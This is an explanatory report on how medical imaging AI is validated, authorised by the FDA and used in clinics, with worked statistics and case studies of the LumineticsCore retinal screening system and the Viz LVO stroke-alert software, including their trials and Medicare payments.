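# Purpose-built and general-purpose AI for medical imaging: validation, approval and clinical use

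## Medical imaging AI and how it is regulated

Medical imaging AI is software, either purpose-built or general-purpose, that analyses X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, mammograms and other medical images. A company develops, tests and sells a purpose-built system for stated medical tasks on stated kinds of image. A general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, takes on any task a user types in, including reading a scan. Almost all the imaging AI that regulators have authorised is purpose-built. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised more than 1,500 devices that contain some AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that, as of September 2026, none of these was generative. A generative device composes something new, such as the text of a report, while other software picks from a fixed list of answers.

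### One head scan, two systems

When a patient comes to an emergency department after a fall, doctors may order a CT scan of the head to look for bleeding inside the skull. Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a product from the Canadian company mlHealth 360 that the FDA cleared for sale in November 2025, could process this scan. The hospital's worklist program, which holds the radiologists' queue of scans, sends the images to Scaida and receives a single finding of either suspected bleeding or none. Scaida has no screen of its own and does not show where the blood is. Its maker tested it on five types of bleeding, but the finding does not specify which of the five might be present. The FDA's clearance documents (2025) limit its use to patients aged 22 and over. Scaida does not remove any scans from the queue, and the radiologist still has to read every image in full.

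A user can ask a chatbot anything about the same images, including where the bleed is, how old it is, whether it needs surgery and what the doctor should tell the family. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and several other models on brain images. The tasks included localising and describing, neither of which Scaida does.

Describing purpose-built and general-purpose AI as "narrow" and "broad" conflates three separate matters: how broad the underlying model is, how narrow the product's intended use is, and who is responsible for the result. A product with a very narrow use can be built on a very broad model. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, gives the example of a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt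 to many tasks. The same foundation model could underlie two products with different intended uses: a tool that identifies tumour tissue on a biopsy image, and a chatbot that discusses the image with any user.

A manufacturer that builds someone else's software into a device remains responsible for the device, even though it doesn't control how that software is developed. The FDA took this position on off-the-shelf software long before anyone wanted to use a chatbot's model in medical imaging. With a third-party foundation model, the manufacturer may not know what data the developer used or when the model changed. Responsibility for the individual patient is a separate question. In Scaida's case, the radiologist makes the diagnosis whether or not there is an alert.

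### Intended use

In US law a product is a medical device if, among other criteria, its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR) lets the FDA infer intent from labels, advertising, statements by company representatives, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. A company can also show intent by offering a product for a purpose that it neither labels nor advertises, if it knows about that use. However, once the FDA has authorised a device, the maker's knowledge that doctors use it for something else does not by itself count as intending the new use.

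How this applies to chatbots is open to argument, because a disclaimer is only one of several pieces of evidence. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA said it intends to regulate software that analyses a particular patient's data and returns a diagnosis, whether to a doctor or to the patient. But according to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots are currently outside the agency's purview.

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA continued to base regulation on a device's intended use. Manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model inside it, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Model developers could file confidential information for device makers to cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that such a filing would not authorise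 the model for any medical use. These are still proposals, and the FDA took comments on them until 19 October 2026.

The principle is harder to apply to generative output, as the FDA recognises. Its 2024 briefing describes a tool that summarises a conversation between doctor and patient. If the tool invents a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned, it has done something its maker never claimed it would do, and the limits of its intended use become unclear. Scaida cannot go beyond its intended use in this way, because its output can be wrong in only two ways.

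### The American routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, which it describes in *Regulatory Controls*. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and truthful labelling. Class II devices also need special controls, which the agency writes for a particular type of device. Class III devices are high-risk and need premarket approval (PMA), the most stringent route. For a PMA, the maker must give scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

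Any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 automatically starts in class III, the highest class, however harmless it is, and stays there until the FDA acts. Makers of imaging software nearly always want to get their products out of class III, and there are two main ways to do it.

The usual route to the US market is 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. For Scaida, mlHealth 360's bleeding alert, the predicate was an earlier alert, InferRead CT Stroke.AI. A table in the FDA summary compares the two and lists the same users, patients and kind of scan for both. The only difference the table records is that InferRead shows a preview of the images and Scaida does not. mlHealth 360 ran no clinical tests, arguing that its other evidence already showed equivalence, and the FDA cleared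 the product. Showing that a new product resembles an old one does not establish that either helps patients.

The second way is De Novo classification, for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. Viz.ai, a maker of stroke-alert software, applied for it in September 2017. In February 2018 the FDA put the product into class II, creating a new category (FDA, *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software*, 2020). Competitors could then enter that category by the easier 510(k) route, as Scaida did nearly eight years later.

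By law the FDA has 120 days to decide a De Novo request, but the two AI devices that came through this route between April and June 2026 took 328 and 485 days from receipt to decision, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). Traditional 510(k)s in the same quarter took a median of 170.5 days, and Special 510(k)s, a shorter form for changes to a product that already has clearance, took 29. Even a product that creates a new device category tends to start with a narrow claim. One of the two De Novo devices, neuropacs, classifies MRI patterns associated with Parkinson's disease and two similar disorders, and the FDA allows it only as a supplement to a neurologist's assessment and other tests.

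Most companies take the shorter 510(k) route. *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) reports that 96% of the devices on the agency's July 2025 list of AI devices came through 510(k), 3% through De Novo and 1% through premarket approval.

The equivalent permission in the European Union is the CE mark, which a maker uses to declare that its product meets EU requirements. For most imaging software, a private certifier called a notified body must first check the maker's evidence.

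### Triage, detection and diagnosis

The FDA divides class II image-reading software by how it helps the radiologist. Triage software (CADt) moves urgent scans up the queue, detection software (CADe) marks suspicious areas, and diagnosis software (CADx) characterises them. The definitions below come from the 2020 triage order, FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) and eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*.

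| Category | What the radiologist gets | Outside the category | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADt | An alert that a scan may be urgent | Marking a place on the image; taking scans out of the queue | Effective triage, for example a shorter wait for flagged scans; accuracy of the software alone |
| CADe | Marks on places that may be abnormal | Triage; recommending a diagnosis | Better performance by readers who use it |
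| CADx | Information about a lesion, such as how suspicious it looks | Making the diagnosis or choosing the treatment | Better performance by readers who use it; accuracy of the software alone |

A fourth category, CADe/x, combines detection and diagnosis. A product's category determines which tests its maker has to run. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA insisted in an April 2026 letter that the categories are not interchangeable. Testing whether software finds a lesion requires different methods from testing the score it gives a lesion that the user has already picked out.

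Makers of triage software have the lightest burden of proof. They do not have to show that it helps anyone read scans better, because in theory it only changes the order in which radiologists read them. Reordering can still cause harm, since moving one patient up the queue moves others down. The FDA lists this among the risks of the category, along with the danger that a clinician will treat the alert as a diagnosis.

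### Why images came first

Radiology accounted for 77% of the devices in Lenz's count, partly because scanners from different manufacturers can save images in a shared format, DICOM. Scaida's test set came from GE, Siemens and Toshiba machines, and the software could process images from all three. Hospitals also keep their old scans, so a developer can train and test a product without waiting for new patients.

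Testers can also usually work out the right answer for an old scan from a biopsy, the patient's later illness or a panel of experts. mlHealth 360 used three neuroradiologists and let the most experienced one break ties. Mistakes are also easy to count when software has a fixed set of outputs, such as "suspected bleeding" and "nothing suspected", but nobody can list everything that a generative device might write. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA accepts in an August 2026 paper that the range of outputs may be too large to test, and raises the possibility of assessing such devices somewhat like doctors, with examinations and supervised practice.

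Most imaging models train on past data alone, and prospective trials remain relatively scarce, according to RSNA, the North American radiology society. Even when doctors can check the software's answer later, the check may come too late to help the patient. In its April 2026 letter, the FDA pointed out that without a biopsy, a physician looking at a suspicious mark on a screening mammogram cannot know for certain whether the software is right.

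### What the test figures mean

Three measures recur in studies of these products. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that the software flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, which matters most to a doctor looking at an alert.

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans through a product, and 10 of the patients have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, which sounds good. The software flags 9 of the 10 sick patients. It also flags 10% of the 990 healthy ones, which makes 99 false alerts. Of 108 alerts, 9 are right, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. (The silence is worth more: of the 892 scans without a flag, 891 are healthy.) In general,

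positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease. When prevalence is low, the healthy group is so large that even a small error rate in it swamps the true alerts.

Scaida's own test shows how much the reliability of an alert depends on how common bleeding is. The maker tested the product on 294 stored scans, 63.9% of which showed bleeding. Sensitivity was 86.7% (95% confidence interval 81.1 to 90.8) and specificity was 88.7% (81.2 to 93.4), which met the target of keeping the lower end of both intervals above 80%. That comes to about 163 true alerts and 12 false ones, a positive predictive value of 93%. In a hospital where one head scan in ten shows bleeding, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 87 true alerts and 102 false ones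 per 1,000 scans, so more than half the alerts would be wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the product is used for. A false triage alert makes a radiologist look at a normal scan early, while a false alarm in cancer screening can lead to a biopsy for a healthy person.

### From a model to routine use

A model that reads scans well still has to go through many steps before it becomes part of ordinary care. A standalone test first compares the software's results with a reference diagnosis, usually on stored scans. In a reader study, doctors then read the same scans with and without the software. After that, the maker needs authorisation, someone has to agree to pay, and the hospital has to install the product and connect it to its other systems. An outcome trial tests whether patients do better. Monitoring checks for drift, a change in performance after launch caused by changes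 in the patients, scanners or software.

Few products go through all these steps, and the law does not require them to. Scaida gained authorisation on the basis of a standalone test. When the FDA moved several kinds of detection software from class III down to class II in 2020, one commenter asked it to require data from actual use. The FDA declined, though it kept its general power to order such surveillance. It replied that it had regulated these products for nearly 20 years without such studies and had received no reports of problems with them in the past ten years. The lack of reports offers limited reassurance, because an error that nobody notices does not get reported. The FDA itself argued in a letter of April 2026 that the true state of a patient's disease may not be known before a wrong output leads to a misdiagnosis.

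Checking a product's accuracy in clinical use is also difficult. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used language models to determine from radiologists' reports which of 29,766 head CTs processed by a commercial bleeding detector showed a bleed. Human reviewers checked 1,490 of the reports. The most precise of the nine models, GPT-4o, was right 83% of the time when it concluded that a report described bleeding. A hospital that relies on this method therefore has to separate the language model's errors from the detector's.

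The eight cases below reach very different points along this path. They run from the narrowest, a system that makes one diagnosis, to the most general, chatbots that will answer any question about any image.

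## LumineticsCore: one diagnosis made without a doctor

LumineticsCore is a purpose-built system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. A staff member in a primary care clinic takes the photographs, the software returns a result within seconds, and no eye specialist looks at the pictures. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 under its original name, IDx-DR. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis on its own.

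The argument for diagnosing retinopathy without a specialist is that too few patients see one. Treatment works best when doctors find retinopathy early, so guidelines tell people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of American patients kept to the schedule, and that this share had not risen in 15 years. Testing patients at a clinic they already visit saves them a separate appointment.

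### From photograph to result

The operator photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and once on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. One algorithm checks whether the four pictures are good enough and, if they are not, prompts the operator to take new ones. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times.

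A second algorithm then makes the diagnosis. It has separate detectors for the classic signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages, fatty deposits and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), and another program combines their findings into one answer. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the clinic sees one of two results. Either the software has detected "more than mild" retinopathy and the patient should see an eye care professional, or it has not and the patient should come back in 12 months. "More than mild" means level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling of the central retina (macular oedema), in at least one eye. The software is therefore designed to give a patient with mild retinopathy a negative result.

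### The pivotal trial

Michael Abràmoff, the founder of IDx, led the trial at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017. It enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. IDx, which makes the software, paid for the study. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient and kept IDx from accessing the results until the data were final. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training.

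After the clinic's own staff had finished, a certified photographer took a second, better set of pictures of each participant. These were stereoscopic, covered more than twice as much of the retina and came with an OCT scan, which measures the retina's thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, and their grade, based on more information than the software had, served as the reference diagnosis.

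The trial had both a reference grade and a software result for 819 participants. The readers found disease in 198 of them, and the software flagged 173 of those, a sensitivity of 87.4% (87.2% in the trial's statistical model). The software correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Midway through the trial, the clinics began seeking out patients with high blood sugar to find enough disease, and correcting for this raised the specificity to 90.7%. The software could use the pictures of 96.1% of participants with a reference grade, although nearly a quarter needed the eye drops first.

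An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the ten-point drop to the tougher reference standard, the novice photographers and a less selected group of patients. All three are closer to ordinary practice than the laboratory conditions were, which is a reason to discount laboratory figures for other products too.

The missing participants are a limited concern. Forty had no reference grade, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Another 33 had pictures that the software rejected, and ten of them had the disease, but in practice the clinic should refer patients whose pictures are rejected.

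### How much 198 patients can prove

Only people with the disease say anything about sensitivity. The sampling error on a proportion p measured in n people is roughly

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n].

With p = 0.874 and n = 198 this comes to 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so from about 83% to 92%. (The published interval, from the trial's statistical model, is 81.8% to 91.2%.)

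The sensitivity estimate was easily precise enough for the trial's formal test, which was whether it could rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less. The company had agreed its targets with the FDA beforehand. The paper also describes the result as exceeding 85%. The estimate does, but its confidence interval extends below 85%. To rule out 85% with the same observed sensitivity, the trial would have needed about 750 participants with the disease, and so more than 3,000 in all.

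The trial's size follows from the same arithmetic. The planners assumed a true sensitivity of 85% and called for 149 participants with the disease. The software would then pass if it detected about 82% of them, which a system with a true sensitivity of 85% would do roughly 85 times in 100. Specificity required another 682 participants without the disease, for a total of 831, so 900 was enough.

This works because there is only one claim to test. Rarer findings are harder to test, even in this trial. OCT showed swelling at the centre of the retina in just 19 participants, and the software flagged 16 of them. That is 84%, with a confidence interval from 60% to 97%, which is too wide to be of much use. Finding 149 such patients at the same rate would take about 6,400 participants. A product that diagnosed ten eye diseases would need a separate sample-size calculation for each, and most would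 require a bigger trial than this one.

### What the FDA allowed

IDx had a breakthrough designation, which gives a developer priority contact with FDA reviewers. The agency received the De Novo request on 12 January 2018 and granted it on 11 April, 89 days later and within the 120-day limit. The decision put the product in class II and created a new category, retinal diagnostic software.

The FDA authorized the product only for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only for pictures from one camera, the Topcon NW400, according to the agency's decision summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. Makers in the new category must test their software under the conditions in which clinics will use it, train the operators and define in advance how large a software change must be to threaten safety or effectiveness. For IDx-DR, a change that large required a new 510(k). The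 company obtained a 510(k) for a later version in June 2022, according to FDA's *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022).

The FDA also had to decide whether the software's mistakes would be acceptable with no specialist checking. It reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later test could catch what an earlier one missed, and that a false alarm only sends patients to an examination they should have every year anyway. The trial gave some support for this, since the software missed 25 people but found everyone whose retinopathy had reached level 43 on the severity scale, including all 16 with the most advanced form.

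A weaker part of the reasoning was that patients would still see an eye doctor as usual for other conditions, and that these visits would catch some of the missed retinopathy. It was weaker because the whole case for the product was that many patients do not go. The label includes a warning that the software does not check for glaucoma, and in the trial it did not flag six of the 11 people whose optic discs had an enlarged central cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. A patient with a negative result could easily assume that their eyes are healthy.

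### Who answers for a wrong result

If no doctor reads the images, it is hard to see why a doctor should be liable for the result. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, says in a brochure that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms" and that it is alone in doing so. A March 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, also calls the arrangement exceptional.

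The promise is easier to make for LumineticsCore than for most products because the software makes only one diagnosis, and a trial has measured how often it is wrong. The promise covers only the algorithm, though, and much can go wrong elsewhere, for instance when a clinic gets a positive result and never arranges the referral.

In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023), which Abràmoff co-wrote, Saenz, Harned and colleagues expect courts to side with physicians who follow a well-validated system. They see more legal risk for a physician who ignores a correct result and harms the patient. They add that a developer can use its contract to cap the total it would pay a hospital, or to make the hospital bear the cost when the hospital's staff are at fault. A clinic would therefore need to read the contract to know how far the brochure's sentence protects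 it. Saenz and colleagues expect the law to become clear only once courts have ruled on actual cases.

### Rivals and a billing code

Two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, followed in the United States. The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues tested AEYE-DS in three pivotal studies with more than 1,200 patients, reported in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026).

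Products for the same task can perform very differently. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison of seven unnamed algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. In a test of eight CE-marked systems on about 200,000 English screening visits, the systems flagged between 4% and 61% of people with healthy retinas, depending on the product. A buyer can't assume that one product's trial results are a good guide to another's accuracy.

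US clinics bill insurers by numbered codes, and the code for AI reading of retinal pictures, 92229, arrived only in January 2021, nearly three years after the FDA's decision. The earlier codes for remote reading were designed for a human reader. In 2019 they paid about $16 and $37, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for teleophthalmology for remote diabetic eye screening*, and many practices used a better-paid photography code instead.

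Even then, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, let its regional contractors set the price. Several paid $54.51, but the one covering Kentucky and Ohio paid less, which the American Academy of Ophthalmology complained about in *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*. Medicare set a national price in 2022. AEYE Health, which makes AEYE-DS and has an interest in making the test look profitable, put the average payment in 2025 at roughly $45 to $55. Billing is still not routine. CPT Assistant's *Coding Clarification*, published in May 2026, cites "ongoing questions" about when to use which retinal code.

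### Whether more patients get examined

The best evidence that the system itself changes what happens to patients comes from a randomised trial in young people. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 either to an AI examination during a diabetes clinic visit or to a referral with education about why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had had an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group. The FDA had not authorised the product for patients this young, and Abràmoff was again a co-author. The AI group's 100% rate is partly explained by the patients already being in the clinic, but the product is meant to be used that way.

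Wolf and colleagues also report that 16 of the 25 patients with a positive result (64%) went on to see an eye specialist, compared with 22% of the control group. This comparison needs care because the first group had just heard that they might have eye disease, while the control group had heard only that they should have a check. A retina specialist who reviewed the AI group's pictures put the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. If that review covered all 81 patients, about 15 of the 25 positives were false alarms.

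Trials elsewhere, some with other products, had similar results. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a follow-up appointment after AI screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). It rates the certainty as low, because the studies differed widely and several added reminders or phone calls. The most informative of the six is Mathenge and colleagues' trial in Rwanda, where software graded every patient and only the timing of the result varied. Attendance was 51.5% among patients who got their result immediately and 39.6% among those who got it three to five days later. So speed accounts for some of the benefit, and a human grader who gave results immediately might achieve much the same.

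LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports the largest of these trials, in which 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania had either AI-supported or standard screening. Among those with disease that needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group reached a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. Nearly two-thirds of the patients in the AI group who needed a referral still did not reach a clinic in that time. All of these trials measured attendance, so they do not show that AI screening reduces blindness.

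Ordinary clinics also get more ungradable images than the pivotal trial did. One US programme in Leigh and colleagues' review used IDx-DR without pupil-dilating drops, and 35% of its images were ungradable. The drops solve much of this problem, but they take up to half an hour to work, which is long for a primary care visit.

### Slow uptake and what explains it

Hutton (2024) reports in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* that Shah and colleagues searched the records of 62 US healthcare organisations for the new billing code. They found that 3,440 of nearly five million patients with diabetes had had an AI eye test since 2021. The rate was 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023.

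These figures may mean that approval was never the main obstacle, since almost nobody was using the test five years after the FDA approved it. England's experience also fits this reading. Its national programme, which invites people with diabetes to have their eyes photographed and has trained staff grade the images, screened 82.7% of those invited in 2017–18. By 2009–10, without autonomous AI, retinopathy was already no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there.

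The reply is that the test had no fair chance before 2022. At first clinics had no billing code for it, and later the price varied by state. Many clinics also had no quick way to get a patient with a positive result to a specialist. Insurance claims show use rising once Medicare set a national price. These obstacles explain the first three years well, but 2022 and 2023 less well. The hospital records show no growth in AI testing in those two years. Remote reading by people grew by 185% from its 2021 level over the same period, under codes that had generally paid less, so something other than the fee was limiting use of the AI test.

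Part of the answer may be that patients gain more than clinics do. In Atta (2026), AI screening in primary care cut the cost of each diagnosed case by about 52%, but most of the saving was in indirect costs to patients and their carers. The clinic has to provide the camera and staff time and pay the software fee. Makers have been trying to reduce that burden. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 test at eight clinics of a Digital Diagnostics version that uses a cheaper handheld camera and takes one picture per eye. In 2026, AEYE Health announced that it was expanding a link that lets doctors order its test inside Epic, a widely used patient-record system.

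It is hard to tell how much this has changed actual use. The March 2026 review repeats the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics, which doesn't show how many patients each clinic tests. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reported that closing the screening gap was still the topic of a talk at the American Academy of Ophthalmology's meeting in October 2026. FDA authorisation was necessary, since clinics could not have billed for an unauthorised test, but it was probably the easiest step. It took 89 days, and eight years later fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes have the eye examinations they should.

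## Viz LVO: stroke alerts and how hospitals are paid for them

Viz LVO is a purpose-built system that checks CT scans of the head for a blocked large artery, called a large vessel occlusion (LVO), and alerts a stroke specialist by phone. The main emergency treatment is thrombectomy, in which a specialist passes a thin tube through the arteries, usually from the groin, and pulls out the clot. Brain tissue dies while the patient waits, so stroke teams measure delays in minutes. The FDA authorised the software under its original name, ContaCT, in February 2018, two months before it authorised LumineticsCore.

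### What the alert does

Without the software, a radiologist reads the scan, recognises the blockage and phones the specialist. With it, the hospital also sends a copy of each CT angiogram (a CT scan with injected dye that makes the arteries visible) to a server run by the maker, Viz.ai. According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, the 2018 algorithm first rejected scans it could not use, such as those with metal clips in the brain. It then traced the large arteries and measured how far the dye extended along them. If the distance was below a fixed threshold of 60 mm, the specialist got a notification with a link to compressed images.

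The preview is for information only. The specialist has to open the full images on a diagnostic workstation before making any decision about care, and a radiologist still reads every scan.

### Why an alert was easier to authorise than a diagnosis

Viz.ai reported a sensitivity of 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2 to 92.5) and a specificity of 89.6% (83.7 to 93.9) for Viz LVO, both within half a percentage point of the results for LumineticsCore, the retinal system. But IDx got LumineticsCore's figures from a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics, while Viz.ai used 300 stored scans, about half of them showing a blockage, from two sites. Viz.ai ran no reader study, on the grounds that the software had no diagnostic output beyond the notification.

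If Viz LVO misses a blockage, no alert goes out, but the radiologist still reads the scan at the usual time, whereas a patient whose disease LumineticsCore misses goes home and is not tested again for a year. A false alert from Viz LVO takes a few minutes of the specialist's time. The FDA concluded that there was "no direct risk to the patient".

This reasoning assumes that doctors work as they would without the software. A radiologist who relies on the alerts might be slower to open a scan that did not trigger one, which would delay the patient's treatment if the software had missed a blockage. The FDA's safeguards against misuse of the alerts were labelling and design checks. False alerts may also be more of a burden than expected from the test. As with Scaida, more than half the alerts would be wrong if only one scan in ten showed a blockage, and some would come in the middle of the night.

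Viz.ai also had to show that its alert would reach the specialist sooner. Only 85 of the 300 radiology reports recorded when the radiologist told the specialist, and 44 of those were for blockages the software had detected. In these 44 cases, the average time from scan to notification was 58.7 minutes in ordinary practice and 7.3 minutes with the software. The FDA acknowledged that the selection of cases might bias the result, but thought the 51-minute gap was too large for this to matter. The comparison leaves out the blockages the software missed, where it would have saved no time. It also measures only the time to notification, and because the scans were old, no patient got treatment sooner.

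Viz.ai later used the 510(k) route that this decision had opened to its competitors. FDA records show that the agency cleared Viz ICH, an alert for bleeding in the brain, in March 2020, 79 days after receiving the application. In February 2023 the FDA cleared Viz AAA, for aneurysms (bulges) of the abdominal aorta, under the same regulation. Viz.ai claims that its software only sends an alert, both for strokes and for aneurysms, though the two conditions have little in common.

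### The Houston trial

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether the alerts lead to faster treatment in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*. Their trial ran at four stroke centres in the Houston area from January 2021 to February 2022. The hospitals switched the software on one at a time, about six weeks apart. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it had more trainees to prepare. The researchers chose this stepped-wedge design over randomising individual patients because staff who were unsure whether to expect an alert might have given worse care.

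The staggered start matters because American stroke centres are always trying to get faster, and their certification partly depends on their speed. In a simple before-and-after study, the software can get credit for improvements that would have happened anyway.

The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, 140 before their hospital began using the software and 103 after. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). When Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues also adjusted for the passage of time, the estimate changed little, but the interval widened to between 0.5 and 22.1 minutes. The software probably speeds up treatment, though the trial can't rule out a trivial effect.

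Eleven minutes is far less than the 51 in Viz.ai's submission to the FDA. After the specialist is told, the team still has to assemble, confirm the finding, move the patient and prepare for the procedure. These were also specialist stroke centres, where doctors may often have suspected a blockage before any radiologist called.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the AI from those of the rest of the product. The app includes an image viewer and a group chat for the care team, and each hospital got these on the same day as the AI alerts. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues think better coordination may explain part of the gain, and that staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see what they were doing. A messaging app without AI could provide some of these benefits.

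### Time saved, disability and death

Faster treatment is only useful if patients recover better. The FDA's 2018 summary cites an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives the average patient 4.2 more days of healthy life. At that rate, saving 11.2 minutes would add about 47 days.

The Houston results neither confirm nor contradict this. Ninety days after the stroke, 42% of patients in the software group could live independently, compared with 32% in the earlier group. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 4.0), so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or considerable harm.

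The trial was too small to answer the question. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

To detect a rise in the share of independent patients from 32% to 42%, a trial would need about 360 patients per group, around three times as many as the Houston trial had. The true effect of an 11-minute saving is probably smaller. If the share rose only from 32% to 35%, a trial would need nearly 3,900 patients per group, and more still if it randomised whole hospitals.

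Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients (31%) to 13 of 103 (13%). The software is unlikely to explain all of this drop, because saving 11 minutes could not plausibly prevent more than half of deaths. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. The comparison was unadjusted, and the later patients had slightly less brain damage on their first scans. Fewer of them had a blocked internal carotid artery (13% against 21%) or a serious bleed after the procedure (2% against 5%), although both differences could be due to chance.

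The trial counted only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it left out anyone whose blockage both the software and the doctors missed.

More recent studies have weaker designs. In *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (2025), Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 84 thrombectomy patients treated before one centre installed Viz LVO in July 2020 with 138 treated afterwards. They report faster treatment after the installation. One of the researchers works for Viz.ai, and the software was installed a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes the two periods hard to compare.

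*Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a 2026 review, summarises another before-and-after study, by Field and colleagues, of 262 patients at an academic centre. The time from arrival to the procedure fell by 15 minutes, close to the Houston figure. Transfers from outlying hospitals that used the software got 37 minutes faster. A larger gain for transfers is plausible, since a small hospital may have no stroke specialist on site, but the Houston trial can't confirm it because it excluded transferred patients.

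### The Medicare add-on

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for an inpatient stay, based mainly on the patient's diagnosis and treatment, so a hospital normally gets nothing extra for using new software. To stop this from discouraging new technology, Medicare can grant a new technology add-on payment for a few years. In September 2020, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, announced a batch of these payments for patients discharged from 1 October (CMS, 2020). Viz LVO received one, the first for a company selling medical AI software, according to the American College of Radiology's *CMS' New Technology Add-On Payment Ruling*.

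The add-on was worth up to $1,040 per use. Medicare pays the hospital 65% of either the technology's cost or the amount by which the cost of the whole stay exceeds the fixed payment, whichever is less. A cap of $1,040 therefore implies that the technology costs $1,600 per patient. The cap is higher than Medicare's 2026 outpatient rates for a scan with contrast dye, which range from about $179 to $801, according to ACR.

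Medicare makes add-on payments for technologies with a substantial clinical benefit. It granted one for Viz LVO about four months before the Houston trial began, when no randomised trial had yet shown such a benefit. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite the add-on, along with FDA authorisation and earlier studies, as a reason they were reluctant to withhold the software for long, so the payment made a long trial harder to justify.

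The payment's term was three years, according to ACR. Medicare renewed the payment in August 2021 for the fiscal year ending in September 2022, and even with a three-year term it would have ended in autumn 2023.

### One hospital's sums

Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year (an invented round figure) for a licence and runs 1,000 stroke scans through the software. It can receive the add-on only for inpatients with traditional Medicare, and it receives the full $1,040 only if the stay costs it at least $1,600 more than the fixed payment. How much of the licence fee the add-on covers depends almost entirely on how many patients meet both conditions.

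| Stays earning the full add-on | Medicare pays | Balance after the licence fee |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | $156,000 | +$56,000 |
| 97 | $100,880 | +$880 |
| 60 | $62,400 | −$37,600 |
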